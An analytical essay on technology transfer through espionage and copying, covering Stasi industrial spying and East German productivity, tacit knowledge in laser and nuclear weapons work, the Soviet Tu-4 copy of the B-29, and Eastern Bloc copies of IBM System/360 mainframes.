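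In the published version, an increase of one standard deviation in stolen information narrowed the TFP gap by 7.3 percentage points and the gap in output per worker by 5.5 points, both measured in logarithms. One standard deviation was about 1.4 items per million euros of output, according to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*. When Glitz and Meyersson looked at output per worker in each country separately, about four fifths of the narrowing came from faster growth in the East. The rest came from slower growth in the West and was too small to distinguish from zero.

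They then calculated that without any industrial espionage, East German TFP as a share of West German TFP would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association expresses the same result the other way round, saying that spying kept relative productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, and puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

A 15% gain over twenty years is about 0.7% a year. This was valuable to East Germany but small compared with the remaining productivity gap. The sector averages in the online appendix imply that a West German worker in computers and electronics produced about seven times as much as an East German one. In food and tobacco, the ratio was about 1.6. These gaps reflect central planning as well as technology, so even a perfect supply of Western designs would not have closed them.

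The Stasi may have concentrated on industries that were going to grow anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this in two ways. First, they used only the variation from informants already active at the start of the period, whom the Stasi couldn't have recruited in response to later plans. Second, they used the sudden loss of informants, which cut off information for reasons unrelated to a sector's prospects. The estimated effect on output per worker was about one and a half times as large with the first method and three times as large with the second. In the 2017 paper, they also report that East German spying had no effect on the productivity gaps between West Germany and other developed countries. If the results merely reflected slow growth in the West German industries the Stasi targeted, those gaps should have narrowed too.

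The estimates rest on only sixteen sectors, few enough that the usual margins of error can be too narrow. With a method designed for small numbers of groups, the main estimate for output per worker has a p-value of 0.125, which means that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in eight. A version for TFP that uses only non-overlapping three-year periods has a lower p-value, 0.05. The results also depend heavily on computers and electronics, the sector with the most stolen information for its size. Without it, the effect on output per worker falls by about a third and is no longer significant by any method, and the effect estimated from long-serving informants disappears.

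To calculate TFP for East Germany, Glitz and Meyersson also assumed that capital's share of income in each sector matched its 1995 to 2006 share in the ten countries that joined the European Union in 2004. Their figures for output per worker don't depend on this assumption and also show a gain from spying. The spying therefore seems likely to have helped, but the estimate of 13.3% is much less certain than a figure given to one decimal place implies.

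### Which thefts paid

Glitz and Meyersson found that relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gains. The number of stolen documents is therefore a poor estimate of the damage from espionage, although it is often the only measure available. The finding also suggests that the Stasi's evaluation department mattered, since somebody had to pick out the few useful items from more than 150,000.

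Stolen information also had a larger effect in sectors that were closer to the West German technological frontier. This fits Abramovitz better than a simple reading of Gerschenkron, on which the most backward sectors should have gained the most because they had the most to borrow. A sector near the frontier probably had engineers who could understand a Western design and suppliers who could make the parts.

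It can also be reconciled with Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen's finding that research helped most in industries far from the frontier. They measured the return to the ability to learn, which should be greatest where there is most to learn, while Glitz and Meyersson measured the return to extra material, which should be greatest where people are best able to use it. Both results fit the idea that catching up depends on the backlog multiplied by the ability to use it. The East German evidence for this is indirect, however, because closeness to the frontier itself reflects past success. Western documents may also have been more relevant to sectors that already made similar products.

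### Whether spying displaced East German research

Stealing technology can weaken a country's own research if managers come to rely on it. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who worked from Stasi files, concluded that East Germany's scientific espionage ultimately failed. In her view, the secrecy it required clashed with the openness science needs, and the country spent money on theft that it could have spent on developing its own technology.

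Glitz and Meyersson agree with part of this. They found that espionage tended to crowd out ordinary R&D, as measured by patents. Sectors that received more stolen information later produced fewer patents. Patents are an imperfect measure here because an office that requires novelty won't grant one for a copied design. A laboratory that switched from inventing to adapting stolen designs would therefore produce fewer patents even if it employed just as many engineers. Adapting Western technology might have taught those engineers things that helped them later, or it might have left them dependent on more stolen information.

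The main productivity estimates also hold patents constant, so they leave out any harm that spying did by reducing East German invention. The appendix gives a hint of the size of that harm. In the version with separate three-year periods, the estimated effect on TFP is about 30% smaller when Glitz and Meyersson don't hold patents constant, as one would expect if lost research cancelled part of the gain, but the margins of error are too wide to say more. Glitz and Meyersson called the programme a success in 2017, which seems right for the two decades they studied. The records stop in 1989, and East Germany ceased to exist the next year, so nobody can observe whether the losses from neglected research would eventually have exceeded the gains from spying.

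The three-year comparisons don't show how long East Germany took to exploit any particular stolen design. They exclude weapons, since the sixteen sectors are civilian, although military technology was among the most common keywords in the database. East Germany was also unusually well prepared to use what it stole. Its engineers read West German documents in their own language, and some worked for firms that shared a past with West German ones, as with the two halves of the optical company Carl Zeiss.

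## Tacit knowledge and the limits of documents

East German engineers were unusually well placed to use stolen West German documents, but even a well-prepared reader may need something that a document leaves out. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, explained why when he remarked that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes the political worry behind this remark. Polanyi believed that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had attacked the freedom of science, and he disliked British proposals for the state to plan research. If much of a scientist's skill is personal, no ministry can possess it, and only people who have done research can manage research well.

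The idea doesn't depend on the politics. Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they do it, and they teach children by showing them and letting them practise. Polanyi's remark leaves open whether people can't put this knowledge into words or just haven't yet. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) argued that some of it may be impossible to write down even in principle. For example, a pupil who can solve equations also knows that x means the same thing in chalk as in ink, and on Tuesday as on Monday. Nobody taught him this as a rule, and a list of all such rules would be endless.

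### Why a document fails its reader

A rival who photographs a bakery's croissant recipe and follows it exactly may still make bad croissants, for four possible reasons. The baker may have left out the resting time on purpose. She may have left out the temperature because she never noticed that her kitchen is colder than most. She may have no words for how the butter should feel. Or the recipe may be complete, but the rival has only ever fried doughnuts and doesn't know what "laminate" means.

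Theft works well against deliberate omissions. If a baker leaves the resting time out of a recipe, his private notebook probably gives it. The notebook won't mention that his kitchen is cold, but someone could discover that this matters by comparing two kitchens. A thief who has only fried doughnuts can learn to read the recipe, though it may take him years. Only the feel of the butter can never be written down, and he may still acquire it by spoiling enough dough, or buy a machine that makes it unnecessary.

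Laboratories often choose this last option. PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only if a laboratory had a technician with "golden hands", according to Dennis. Laboratories can now buy a standard machine and need only learn to use it, so a complementary input has replaced the technician's tacit knowledge.

### The TEA laser

Collins wanted to study how a skill passes between laboratories, and chose a device that either worked or didn't. The TEA laser is a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory operated the first one in early 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found two government laboratories and five university departments in Britain that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique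 to Britain. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. A more detailed journal article followed five months later, and by the time Collins wrote there was a considerable literature. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Talking to someone who only knew about the laser didn't help. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

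Scientists withheld some of the missing information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Another scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a laser that worked only if the wire between its top electrode and a large, heavy component was short. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't show the wire's length. Someone who had only the diagram would naturally put the component on the bench, which made the wire too long. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the component close to the electrode.

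Instructions could also be too strict. One source laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A British laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly by hand, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

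Somebody could have written down the length of the wire or a looser tolerance, so these examples are not much like riding a bicycle. A later article did include scale drawings and even manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to build a laser from it first phoned its authors to check the tolerances. The study therefore shows convincingly that documents failed where personal contact worked, but not that the missing knowledge was impossible to express.

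Collins also concedes that he picked a favourable case, because the field was so new that few of the scientists could have learned its tricks as students. He does not rule out that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how little energy a vibrating crystal loses, about 20 years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the measurement in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of this delay to the failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

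### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

If documents can't hold everything a skilled person knows, a technology could disappear while its documents survive. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons, the technology that strategists most often described as impossible to uninvent. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

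Their first premise is that designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as physics. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories, who described relying on judgement that went beyond their equations and computer programs. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write a classified textbook but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic".

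The wartime history also supports this premise. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that many of them were doing engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

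The second premise is that people learn this judgement from one another and lose it without practice. Young designers worked alongside senior ones, who reviewed their calculations and their interpretation of test results. If all design stopped for long enough, say two generations, nobody with the judgement would be left to teach it.

The third is that the surviving documents would not make up for the loss. A later generation would have to reinvent the weapons, and MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why recreating tacit knowledge should be easier than creating it was. They point out that the Soviet and British programmes both set out to copy an American design and ended up repeating much of the original work. Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, had access to the first laboratory's documents, and its first two tests, in 1953, failed. That is weaker evidence than it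 seems, because Livermore was deliberately trying something new.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in their interviews. Some of the designers opposed a proposed ban on nuclear testing, so they had a motive to say that nobody could do their job without testing. They had also worked mostly on highly sophisticated weapons, and basic ones may need much less judgement.

The third premise seems the most doubtful, and MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify it heavily. A later generation would know that the weapons had worked, could draw on related skills from nuclear power and other industries, and might find a simpler route than past programmes took. They also mention archaeologists who believe they have recovered the lost Stone Age skill of shaping flint, although nobody can be sure that it is the same skill. That uncertainty matters to a historian, but a government that wanted a weapon would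 accept any skill that produced one.

The argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that a long break would make rearmament slower and more expensive. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore had already tested part of the first premise in the 1960s. American officials were worried about which countries would get nuclear weapons next, and the laboratory wanted to know how far a small country could get without secret information. In 1964 it asked two physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work to design a nuclear weapon from published sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966.

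The experiment excluded tacit knowledge more carefully than most studies of the subject. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, describes the rules. The physicists could get help with computing but had to avoid any contact with classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

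After about three man-years, they had a complete design on paper, detailed enough for a machine shop to use. They learned whether it could have worked only after their final briefing at Livermore. One of them, David Dobson, recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

The Nuclear Museum cites a critique by two colleagues at the laboratory, Eby and Germain, who reported that the laboratory's detailed calculations disagreed with the design team's. Government reviewers have blacked out so much of the critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was.

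The team never had to produce nuclear material, make or assemble parts, or test anything. They assumed that their imaginary country already had the laboratories and factories. Their report mentions a typical estimate of $60 million for a plant to produce the nuclear material, plus about $10 million a year to run it, including the salaries of several hundred people. Wellerstein (2012), in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment*, remarks that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with producing the material and making and assembling the parts, and that these men didn't "build" a bomb in any sense.

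The experiment is still good evidence that some people, though not necessarily anyone, can produce a credible basic design without learning from an experienced designer. When asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, and said these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had the tacit knowledge that comes with years of training in physics, and could use two decades of research published since the war. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

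According to the National Security Archive, Frank said that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer.

### How long rediscovery takes

The people who built the first TEA laser and the first atomic bomb had no experts to learn from, so they acquired their tacit knowledge by trial and error. A follower can presumably do the same. Dennis accepts this, and thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will cause more early failures, raise the cost and delay success. MacKenzie and Spinardi come close to the same view when they compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction. If they are right, the need for tacit knowledge doesn't keep followers out, and what matters is how long it delays them.

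How long a follower takes to work out what the documents leave out depends on how often it can try, how much it learns from each trial, and what a failure costs. Suppose a machine has ten details with two possible settings each and works only if all ten are right. If a failed trial shows only that something is wrong, the follower will need about 500 trials on average to find the right one of the 1,024 combinations. If it has an instrument that can check one detail per trial, ten trials are enough. This better feedback cuts the time from nearly a year and a half to ten days at one trial a day, and from more than 40 years to ten months at one trial a month.

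Builders of the TEA laser could run frequent, cheap trials, but when a laser didn't work, they had little idea why. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't explain why the copy failed, and gave up.

Nuclear tests were rare and very expensive, and designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a test mostly gave them an overall result that several explanations might fit. Between 10% and 30% of American tests were meant to improve understanding of the physics and did not directly test a weapon design. When the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, some designers came to trust their calculations more. A later test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

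Trials are also less frequent when a failure could kill people, waste a scarce material or expose a secret project, because the team will prepare longer before each attempt. A rich follower can make up for this by running several teams at once, but only if they share what they learn. The seven British laser laboratories mostly didn't. Collins found that in eight of the 21 possible pairs, the laboratories hadn't heard of each other's work on the laser. When he later told one laboratory about useful progress at another, it didn't try to get in touch. A secret weapons programme has even more reason to keep its teams apart.

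Frequent trials with visible results are not always enough for people to master a process. The Chinese steel plants that had received machines but no training could see how every batch turned out, yet they fell further behind the trained plants. Managers who had to meet output targets may not have cared much about quality. Workers who had never learned why the process worked also probably couldn't tell which of many possible causes had spoiled a batch. If so, they lacked the background to learn from either their own mistakes or Soviet manuals.

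## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber

The Soviet engineers who copied the American B-29 bomber had no American instructors, just as the Chinese steel plants that received only machines had no Soviet instructors. But the engineers had been designing large aircraft for years, and they had three complete B-29s to fly, measure and take apart.

The B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. Its crew sat in pressurised cabins and fired most of its guns by remote control. The usual estimate of the programme's cost is about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) by Walter Boyne, a former director of the National Air and Space Museum. The Soviet Union asked for heavy bombers three times under Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid programme, and Washington refused each time. By the spring of 1945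 the Soviet air force had perhaps 15,000 aircraft, but only about 32 serviceable four-engined bombers of its own, all of an outdated type.

Much of what historians know about the copy comes from Leonid Kerber, a radio and instrument specialist who worked with its chief designer, Andrei Tupolev. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, by the aviation historian Von Hardesty, draws on Kerber's writings and a 1991 interview with him. Because Kerber first told the story in the early 1970s and was writing about his own boss, his anecdotes warrant more caution than the main dates, which other accounts confirm.

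### From internment to service

On 29 July 1944 a B-29 returning from a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Its captain expected his Soviet allies to repair and refuel it. But the Soviet Union was still at peace with Japan, and it interned any American aircraft and crew that landed there after a raid. Another B-29 crashed in Soviet territory, and two more landed intact in November. The Soviets later let the crews leave secretly through Iran, but they kept the bombers.

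For almost a year the Soviets only studied and flew the B-29s. Naval test pilots worked through the manuals found on board, relabelled the switches with the help of an English dictionary, and began test flights in January 1945. On 22 June Stalin ordered Tupolev to drop his own new bomber, the "64", and produce an exact copy of the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's engineers dismantled one aircraft, the *General H. H. Arnold Special*, and kept a second on the ground for reference. The third, *Ramp Tramp*, continued to fly, and crews trained on it.

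According to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, the engineers finished the design work in the first year and the factories produced aircraft in the second. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947. Three Tu-4s appeared at a Moscow air show that August, and Western observers took them for the three missing B-29s. Then a passenger version, the Tu-70, flew past, and the observers realised that the Soviets were building their own. The Tu-70 itself, however, was only partly Soviet-made. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, from Canada's national science museums, explains that it had a new Soviet fuselage on the wings and tail of the dismantled B-29.

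The Tu-4 entered service in 1948 and became fully operational in mid-1949. By 1950 the Soviets had nine regiments of 32 bombers each, and they had built 847 when production ended in 1952, according to the Russian figures in *Tu-4 BULL*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Event | Date | Time since first landing | Time since Stalin's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin's order | 22 June 1945 | 11 months | – |
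| First Tu-4 leaves the factory | 28 February 1947 | 2 years 7 months | 1 year 8 months |
| First flight | 19 May 1947 | 2 years 10 months | 1 year 11 months |
| Fully operational | Mid-1949 | About 5 years | About 4 years |
| First Soviet atomic bomb dropped from an aircraft | 18 October 1951 | 7 years 3 months | 6 years 4 months |

The exploitation time for the B-29 was about four years from the order, or five from the first landing. Popular accounts usually say that the Soviets copied the bomber in two years, which is the time from the order to the first few aircraft. The eleven months between the landing and the order were not all wasted, because the pilots' enthusiastic reports helped to convince Stalin, and Soviet industry was busy with the war against Germany until May 1945.

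The United States Army ordered its first B-29 prototypes in 1940 and sent the bomber into combat in June 1944, so the original also took about four years. The average imitator in Mansfield's sample was quicker than the innovator, but Soviet factories had much more to learn than those firms, and the war had devastated their country.

The first B-29 landed at Vladivostok less than two months after the model entered combat, so the Soviets obtained almost the newest bomber the Americans had. The calendar lag was still about five years when the Tu-4 became fully operational, and nearly all of it was exploitation time.

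### Measuring, weighing and substituting

Tupolev's engineers took the *Arnold* apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order. They measured, photographed, weighed and described every component, and a design team then worked out how to reproduce it. They recorded about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draughtsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings.

Soviet engineers could not copy the aircraft's skin by measurement alone. Its standard thickness was one sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 mm), which Soviet mills could not produce because they worked in metric sizes. If the nearest available sheets had been 1.5 and 1.8 mm thick, for example, the thicker sheet would have made the skin 13% heavier, reducing the fuel or bombs the aircraft could carry, while the thinner one might have been too weak in places. The engineers therefore had to calculate how strong each part needed to be before choosing a sheet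 for it. They used thicknesses between 0.8 and 1.8 mm, and the finished aircraft weighed only about 1% more than the B-29.

Many of the materials were also new to Soviet industry. Engineers analysed each part to find out what it was made of, and the factories then had to change their usual methods to make something similar. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants as especially difficult. Engineers can know what a plastic contains without knowing how to make it, as with Teece's catalyst, so much of this work must have been new development. Soviet factories couldn't make at least one part, tyres large enough for the landing gear, so agents bought some on the war-surplus market in the West.

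The system for aiming the guns looked like the hardest part to copy. Large openings for gunners would have let the air out of the pressurised cabins, so the gunners sat behind transparent domes and controlled turrets elsewhere on the aircraft. Analogue computers made by General Electric aimed the guns, and a gunner could take over any turret he was in a position to aim. The system needed intricate parts and switches that Soviet industry had never made. A team under I. I. Toropov reproduced it, which amazed Tupolev and alarmed Western observers, who had thought it beyond Soviet abilities. It probably helped that computers of that period calculated with motors, gears and circuits that an engineer could take out and test one at a time.

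### Why Stalin forbade changes

Stalin insisted on an exact copy because a change to one part would have led to changes in others. A slightly bulkier radio, for instance, might need a different bracket, which might get in the way of a cable. With hundreds of suppliers working at once, a few such changes could have disrupted the whole schedule. Some suppliers lobbied for their own products or methods, but Tupolev generally made them match the Boeing sample.

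The rule also reduced how much the engineers had to understand. They knew that Boeing's combination of parts worked, even when they didn't know why Boeing had chosen a particular part. As long as they left a detail alone, they didn't need to discover what else depended on it. An exact copy can therefore include some of the designers' tacit knowledge without the copyist acquiring it.

Stalin did allow exceptions. The Tu-4 had Soviet engines and 23 mm cannon in place of the American machine guns, and the engineers also compromised on the wiring and the hydraulic pressure. Each exception meant extra work, but it let the factories use something better or something they already knew how to make.

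In the best-known stories about the Tu-4, Soviet engineers copied the B-29 down to a repair patch on the fuselage and even flak damage on the wings. Kerber told Hardesty that these stories were partly true, and that Tupolev's team reproduced a patch and the exact colours of the interior so that nobody could accuse them of disobeying Stalin. They had good reason to be careful, because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, supervised the project. Hardesty thinks the stories of copied flak damage are exaggerated. The story of the patch is plausible, but it rests mainly on one participant's recollection, and the treatment of the aircraft's skin is much better evidence of how the engineers worked.

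### What the Soviets already had

The Soviet Union was among the leading builders of large aircraft in the 1930s. Tupolev built the world's largest passenger plane in 1935, and according to FAS, the country had the world's largest force of four-engined bombers by 1940. During the war the Soviet Union concentrated on smaller aircraft to support its armies, but many of the designers were still working. Tupolev's deputy, Dmitry Markov, had already adapted an American aircraft for Soviet use.

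The Soviets had a further advantage in engines. Since the 1930s they had been making engines under licence from Wright, the American company that also supplied the B-29's engines, and had developed their own from them. One of these, Arkadiy Shvetsov's ASh-73TK, produced 2,300 horsepower, slightly more than the American engine's 2,200. Because Shvetsov already understood engines of this kind, he didn't have to copy the B-29's engine and could take only the parts he lacked. FAS reports that his engine used the American one's turbocharger design and heat-resistant bearings.

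The early ASh-73TKs overheated and sometimes caught fire, though Soviet engineers eventually solved these problems. CBS News mentions engine fires in a passage about flaws that the Soviets copied, but the Tu-4 did not have the B-29's engine. It seems more likely that both countries had similar problems because they were pushing large air-cooled engines to their limits.

This experience is a better measure of absorptive capacity than the success of the copy itself, because it dates from before the first B-29 landed. An informed observer in 1944 could have correctly predicted that the Soviets would manage the airframe and the engine. They also succeeded with the gun computers, where the same observer would probably have expected them to fail. The observer would also have worried, rightly, about quality, because Soviet factories had spent the war building simple aircraft in huge numbers with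 largely unskilled workers. Early Tu-4s suffered from runaway propellers, faulty de-icing systems and landing gear that failed to extend. During one engine fire, nine of the eleven men on board parachuted out before the fire died down and the pilot landed the plane.

The Soviets also had authority over suppliers. The project involved 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, research institutes and other organisations. Tupolev arranged for each ministry to appoint an official, often a deputy minister, who was responsible for its deliveries and had to explain any delay or bad workmanship to Beria. Tupolev also set up an exhibition on two floors of his offices, with a booth for each major component that named the manager responsible for it. Staff there could telephone the factories for the latest news.

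This was efficient but brutal. People worked 12 to 14 hours a day, and at the busiest times some had only one day off a month. Tupolev had been a prisoner until 1941. A company that wanted to copy a rival's aircraft would have had to persuade its suppliers to take on difficult, unfamiliar work for uncertain profit, and many would have refused.

### What the Americans were flying by then

By the time the Tu-4 became fully operational, the United States had better bombers. In 1948 its air force began flying the B-50, an improved version of the B-29, and the much larger B-36, which had intercontinental range. Its B-47 jet bomber first flew in December 1947, only seven months after the Tu-4 did. American losses of B-29s in the Korean War then reinforced the Soviet view that the Tu-4 was obsolete. The Soviets began to replace it with a jet bomber, the Tu-16, in 1954.

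The Tu-4 could fly 5,400 km with three tonnes of bombs. This was enough to threaten Europe and Japan, but the bomber could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way mission. The Soviets tried to extend its range by refuelling it in the air, but most Tu-4s never received the equipment.

The copy was still valuable to the Soviet Union. A Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb in October 1951, and without the copy the country might have had the bomb for years with no adequate aircraft to carry it. The United States and Canada also spent enormous sums on radar, interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles, partly because of the Tu-4 and partly because they expected better bombers to follow. Western estimates of the number in service went as high as 1,300, about 450 more than the Soviets ever built. The five-year lag mattered less to a government that wanted a credible threat than it would have to an airline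 competing for passengers.

### The copy and the "64"

Tupolev accepted the order reluctantly because he thought his own "64" could beat the B-29 in range and payload. The design was ready by August 1944, with a planned range of 6,500 km carrying four tonnes of bombs. That was better than the Tu-4's 5,400 km with three tonnes, but the "64" never flew, so its planned figures were never tested against practical problems such as engine trouble.

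The main obstacle was equipment. According to a popular history on the website Military Review, which lists work by the director of the Tupolev Museum among its references, the air force inspected a mock-up in September 1944 and asked for many changes, including a radar. It inspected a revised mock-up in February 1945 and asked for more changes. By then its requirements exceeded what Soviet industry could make, particularly in equipment and weapons. Boyne also says that the "64" was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment.

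The same industry then produced equipment of this kind for the Tu-4. By then the factories had working samples, the air force could no longer keep revising its requirements, and the project had Stalin's full backing. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes, because they all came with the same order. If Stalin had told the 900 organisations to copy only the B-29's equipment and put it in Tupolev's airframe, the "64" might have entered service at about the same time as the Tu-4. Tupolev would probably have preferred this, but it would have meant testing a new airframe together with unfamiliar equipment, and fitting each to the other.

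Smithsonian magazine says that copying took a fraction of the time that a Soviet design would have needed, but doesn't estimate how long that would have been. Since the "64" had already reached the mock-up stage, copying the airframe probably saved only a modest amount of time, perhaps a year or two. The samples of radar, instruments and gun controls were likely more valuable. Another design team, under I. F. Nezval, was working on its own long-range bomber in early 1945, but abandoned that work when the government moved the team to the Tu-4.

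### Did the copy modernise Soviet industry?

Boyne and Hardesty both argue that the project's main benefit was a better Soviet aircraft industry rather than the bomber itself. Boyne writes that the project brought the whole industry into the modern age, down to its least important parts supplier. Hardesty, who is a little more cautious, thinks it forced the industry to adopt new materials and techniques and gave it a better base to build on, but that the industry remained technologically inferior to the West.

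There are good reasons to believe some of this. Thousands of workers at the Kazan factory alone had to learn new skills, and hundreds of suppliers had to make parts that would fit and work with everyone else's. They could also compare their parts with Boeing's, which gave them the quick, specific feedback that the builders of the TEA laser lacked. The methods later spread beyond aviation when Sergei Korolev used Tupolev's system of responsible officials in the Soviet space programme.

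But neither historian compares the suppliers before and after the project, for example by how many faulty parts they made or how quickly they could start producing something new. They also don't compare them with Soviet factories outside the project. The industry was also learning from captured German technology and British jet engines at the time, and it would have received a great deal of money anyway as the Cold War began. The project probably improved many suppliers, but nobody has shown that it improved them more than an equally urgent Soviet design would have.

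The copy's successors show more clearly what Tupolev's bureau could do with what it had learned. The bureau enlarged the basic design into the Tu-85, which first flew in January 1951 and had nearly twice the B-29's range. After two prototypes, the government cancelled the Tu-85 in favour of the Tu-95, a much faster turboprop bomber that could fly as far. This Soviet-designed intercontinental bomber began to enter service in 1956, eleven years after Stalin forbade Tupolev to change the B-29.

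## The Eastern Bloc copies of IBM mainframes

Documents helped the Soviet Union and its allies more than captured machines did when they set out to copy a line of IBM mainframes. Twenty years earlier, Tupolev's engineers had learned how to build a B-29 by taking one apart.

The Eastern Bloc copied IBM's System/360 computers, which the company announced in 1964. Earlier computer models had usually needed their own programs, so a customer who outgrew one machine had to rewrite everything for the next. All the System/360 models used the same basic instructions and stored data in the same way. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) gives the example of a small railway yard that tracks its wagons on a small computer. A larger yard can run the same program unchanged on a larger machine from the same family. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 computers.

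The Soviet Union badly needed a family of compatible computers like IBM's System/360. A census in January 1970 found about 5,500 computers there and 62,500 in the United States, according to the popular history *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*. Soviet users had to maintain their own machines, and they modified them so much that two computers of the same model often couldn't run the same programs. Soviet engineers had already designed a compatible family, the Ural-10 series, but it was hard to program and poorly suited to data processing. Goodman doubts that the factories made more than 1,000 of them. Another ministry tried using the System/360's instructions in its own computers, but its circuits weren't good enough. Copying the whole IBM family offered a proven design and a vast stock of programs.

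### From plan to production

In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, describes how the Soviets chose IBM. The state plan for 1966 called for a family of compatible computers named Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series". The job went first to the institute of Sergei Lebedev, one of the country's foremost computer designers, but his scientists were sceptical of compatibility and did little. In January 1967 an official commission concluded that the Soviets should copy the structure of a foreign computer exactly so that foreign programs would run on it, a reason similar to Stalin's for banning changes to the B-29.

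The following month the ministry gave Levin six months to produce a plan based on the System/360. Officials also considered licences for similar machines from Britain's ICL and Germany's Siemens. These would have been cheaper than IBM's, but the government never provided the foreign currency. IBM also documented its machines much better, and Soviet bookshops already sold translations of some of its manuals. The government settled on IBM at the end of 1969.

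The Soviet Union announced the project, officially the Unified System, in December 1967. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined in 1969. Engineers tested the first prototypes in 1971, but the first small batch of the ES-1020 model went back to the Minsk factory for redesign within two months. Serial production began in late 1972, more than two years late. When the partners exhibited the computers in Moscow in May 1973, very little of the equipment was working, according to Holland (1974) in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*.

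Holland also reports that a senior Soviet scientist had leaked the decision to copy IBM about ten years earlier. The Soviets reached serial production some eight years after that leak, but only three years after the official decision of 1969. The plan of 1967 seems the fairest starting point, giving about five years, because Levin's account shows that officials were still comparing foreign designs after 1964.

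Producing the machines in quantity took even longer. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimated that the partners made 40 machines in 1972 and 886 in 1975. The total for 1971 to 1975 was about 1,700, or 10–15% of what the planners had expected.

### What the documents supplied

The best technical account of the copying is the CIA's declassified *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). It concludes that IBM's technical information, both published and proprietary, had helped the Ryad developers more than studying IBM hardware had. According to the agency's 1977 report, the Soviet Union had secretly obtained an unknown number of System/360s in the mid to late 1960s, and East Germany had obtained a computer, major components or both.

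The explanation is probably that the Soviets wanted to copy the System/360's instruction set. A program written for the System/360 will run on any machine that carries out the same instructions with the same results, whatever its circuits look like. IBM described the instructions in manuals because its customers needed to know exactly what each one did. A circuit board from one IBM model showed only how IBM had built that model, often with components that Soviet factories couldn't make.

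IBM computers were still useful for testing. Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that his colleagues realised early on that they couldn't go further without practical experience of genuine machines, and that in 1970 they sent programmers to East Germany, which had one suitable IBM computer. His own institute got its first System/360, bought second-hand, running in 1971. A programmer with a real System/360 could run the same program on the original and the copy and see where the results differed, whereas from a manual he could learn only what ought to happen.

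### Circuits and microcode

Manuals were much less help with the hardware that carried out the instructions. IBM had built the System/360 from hybrid circuits, in which separate tiny components sit together on a base. Ryad used newer monolithic integrated circuits, each made in a single piece of silicon. The Soviets took this technology from another American company, Texas Instruments.

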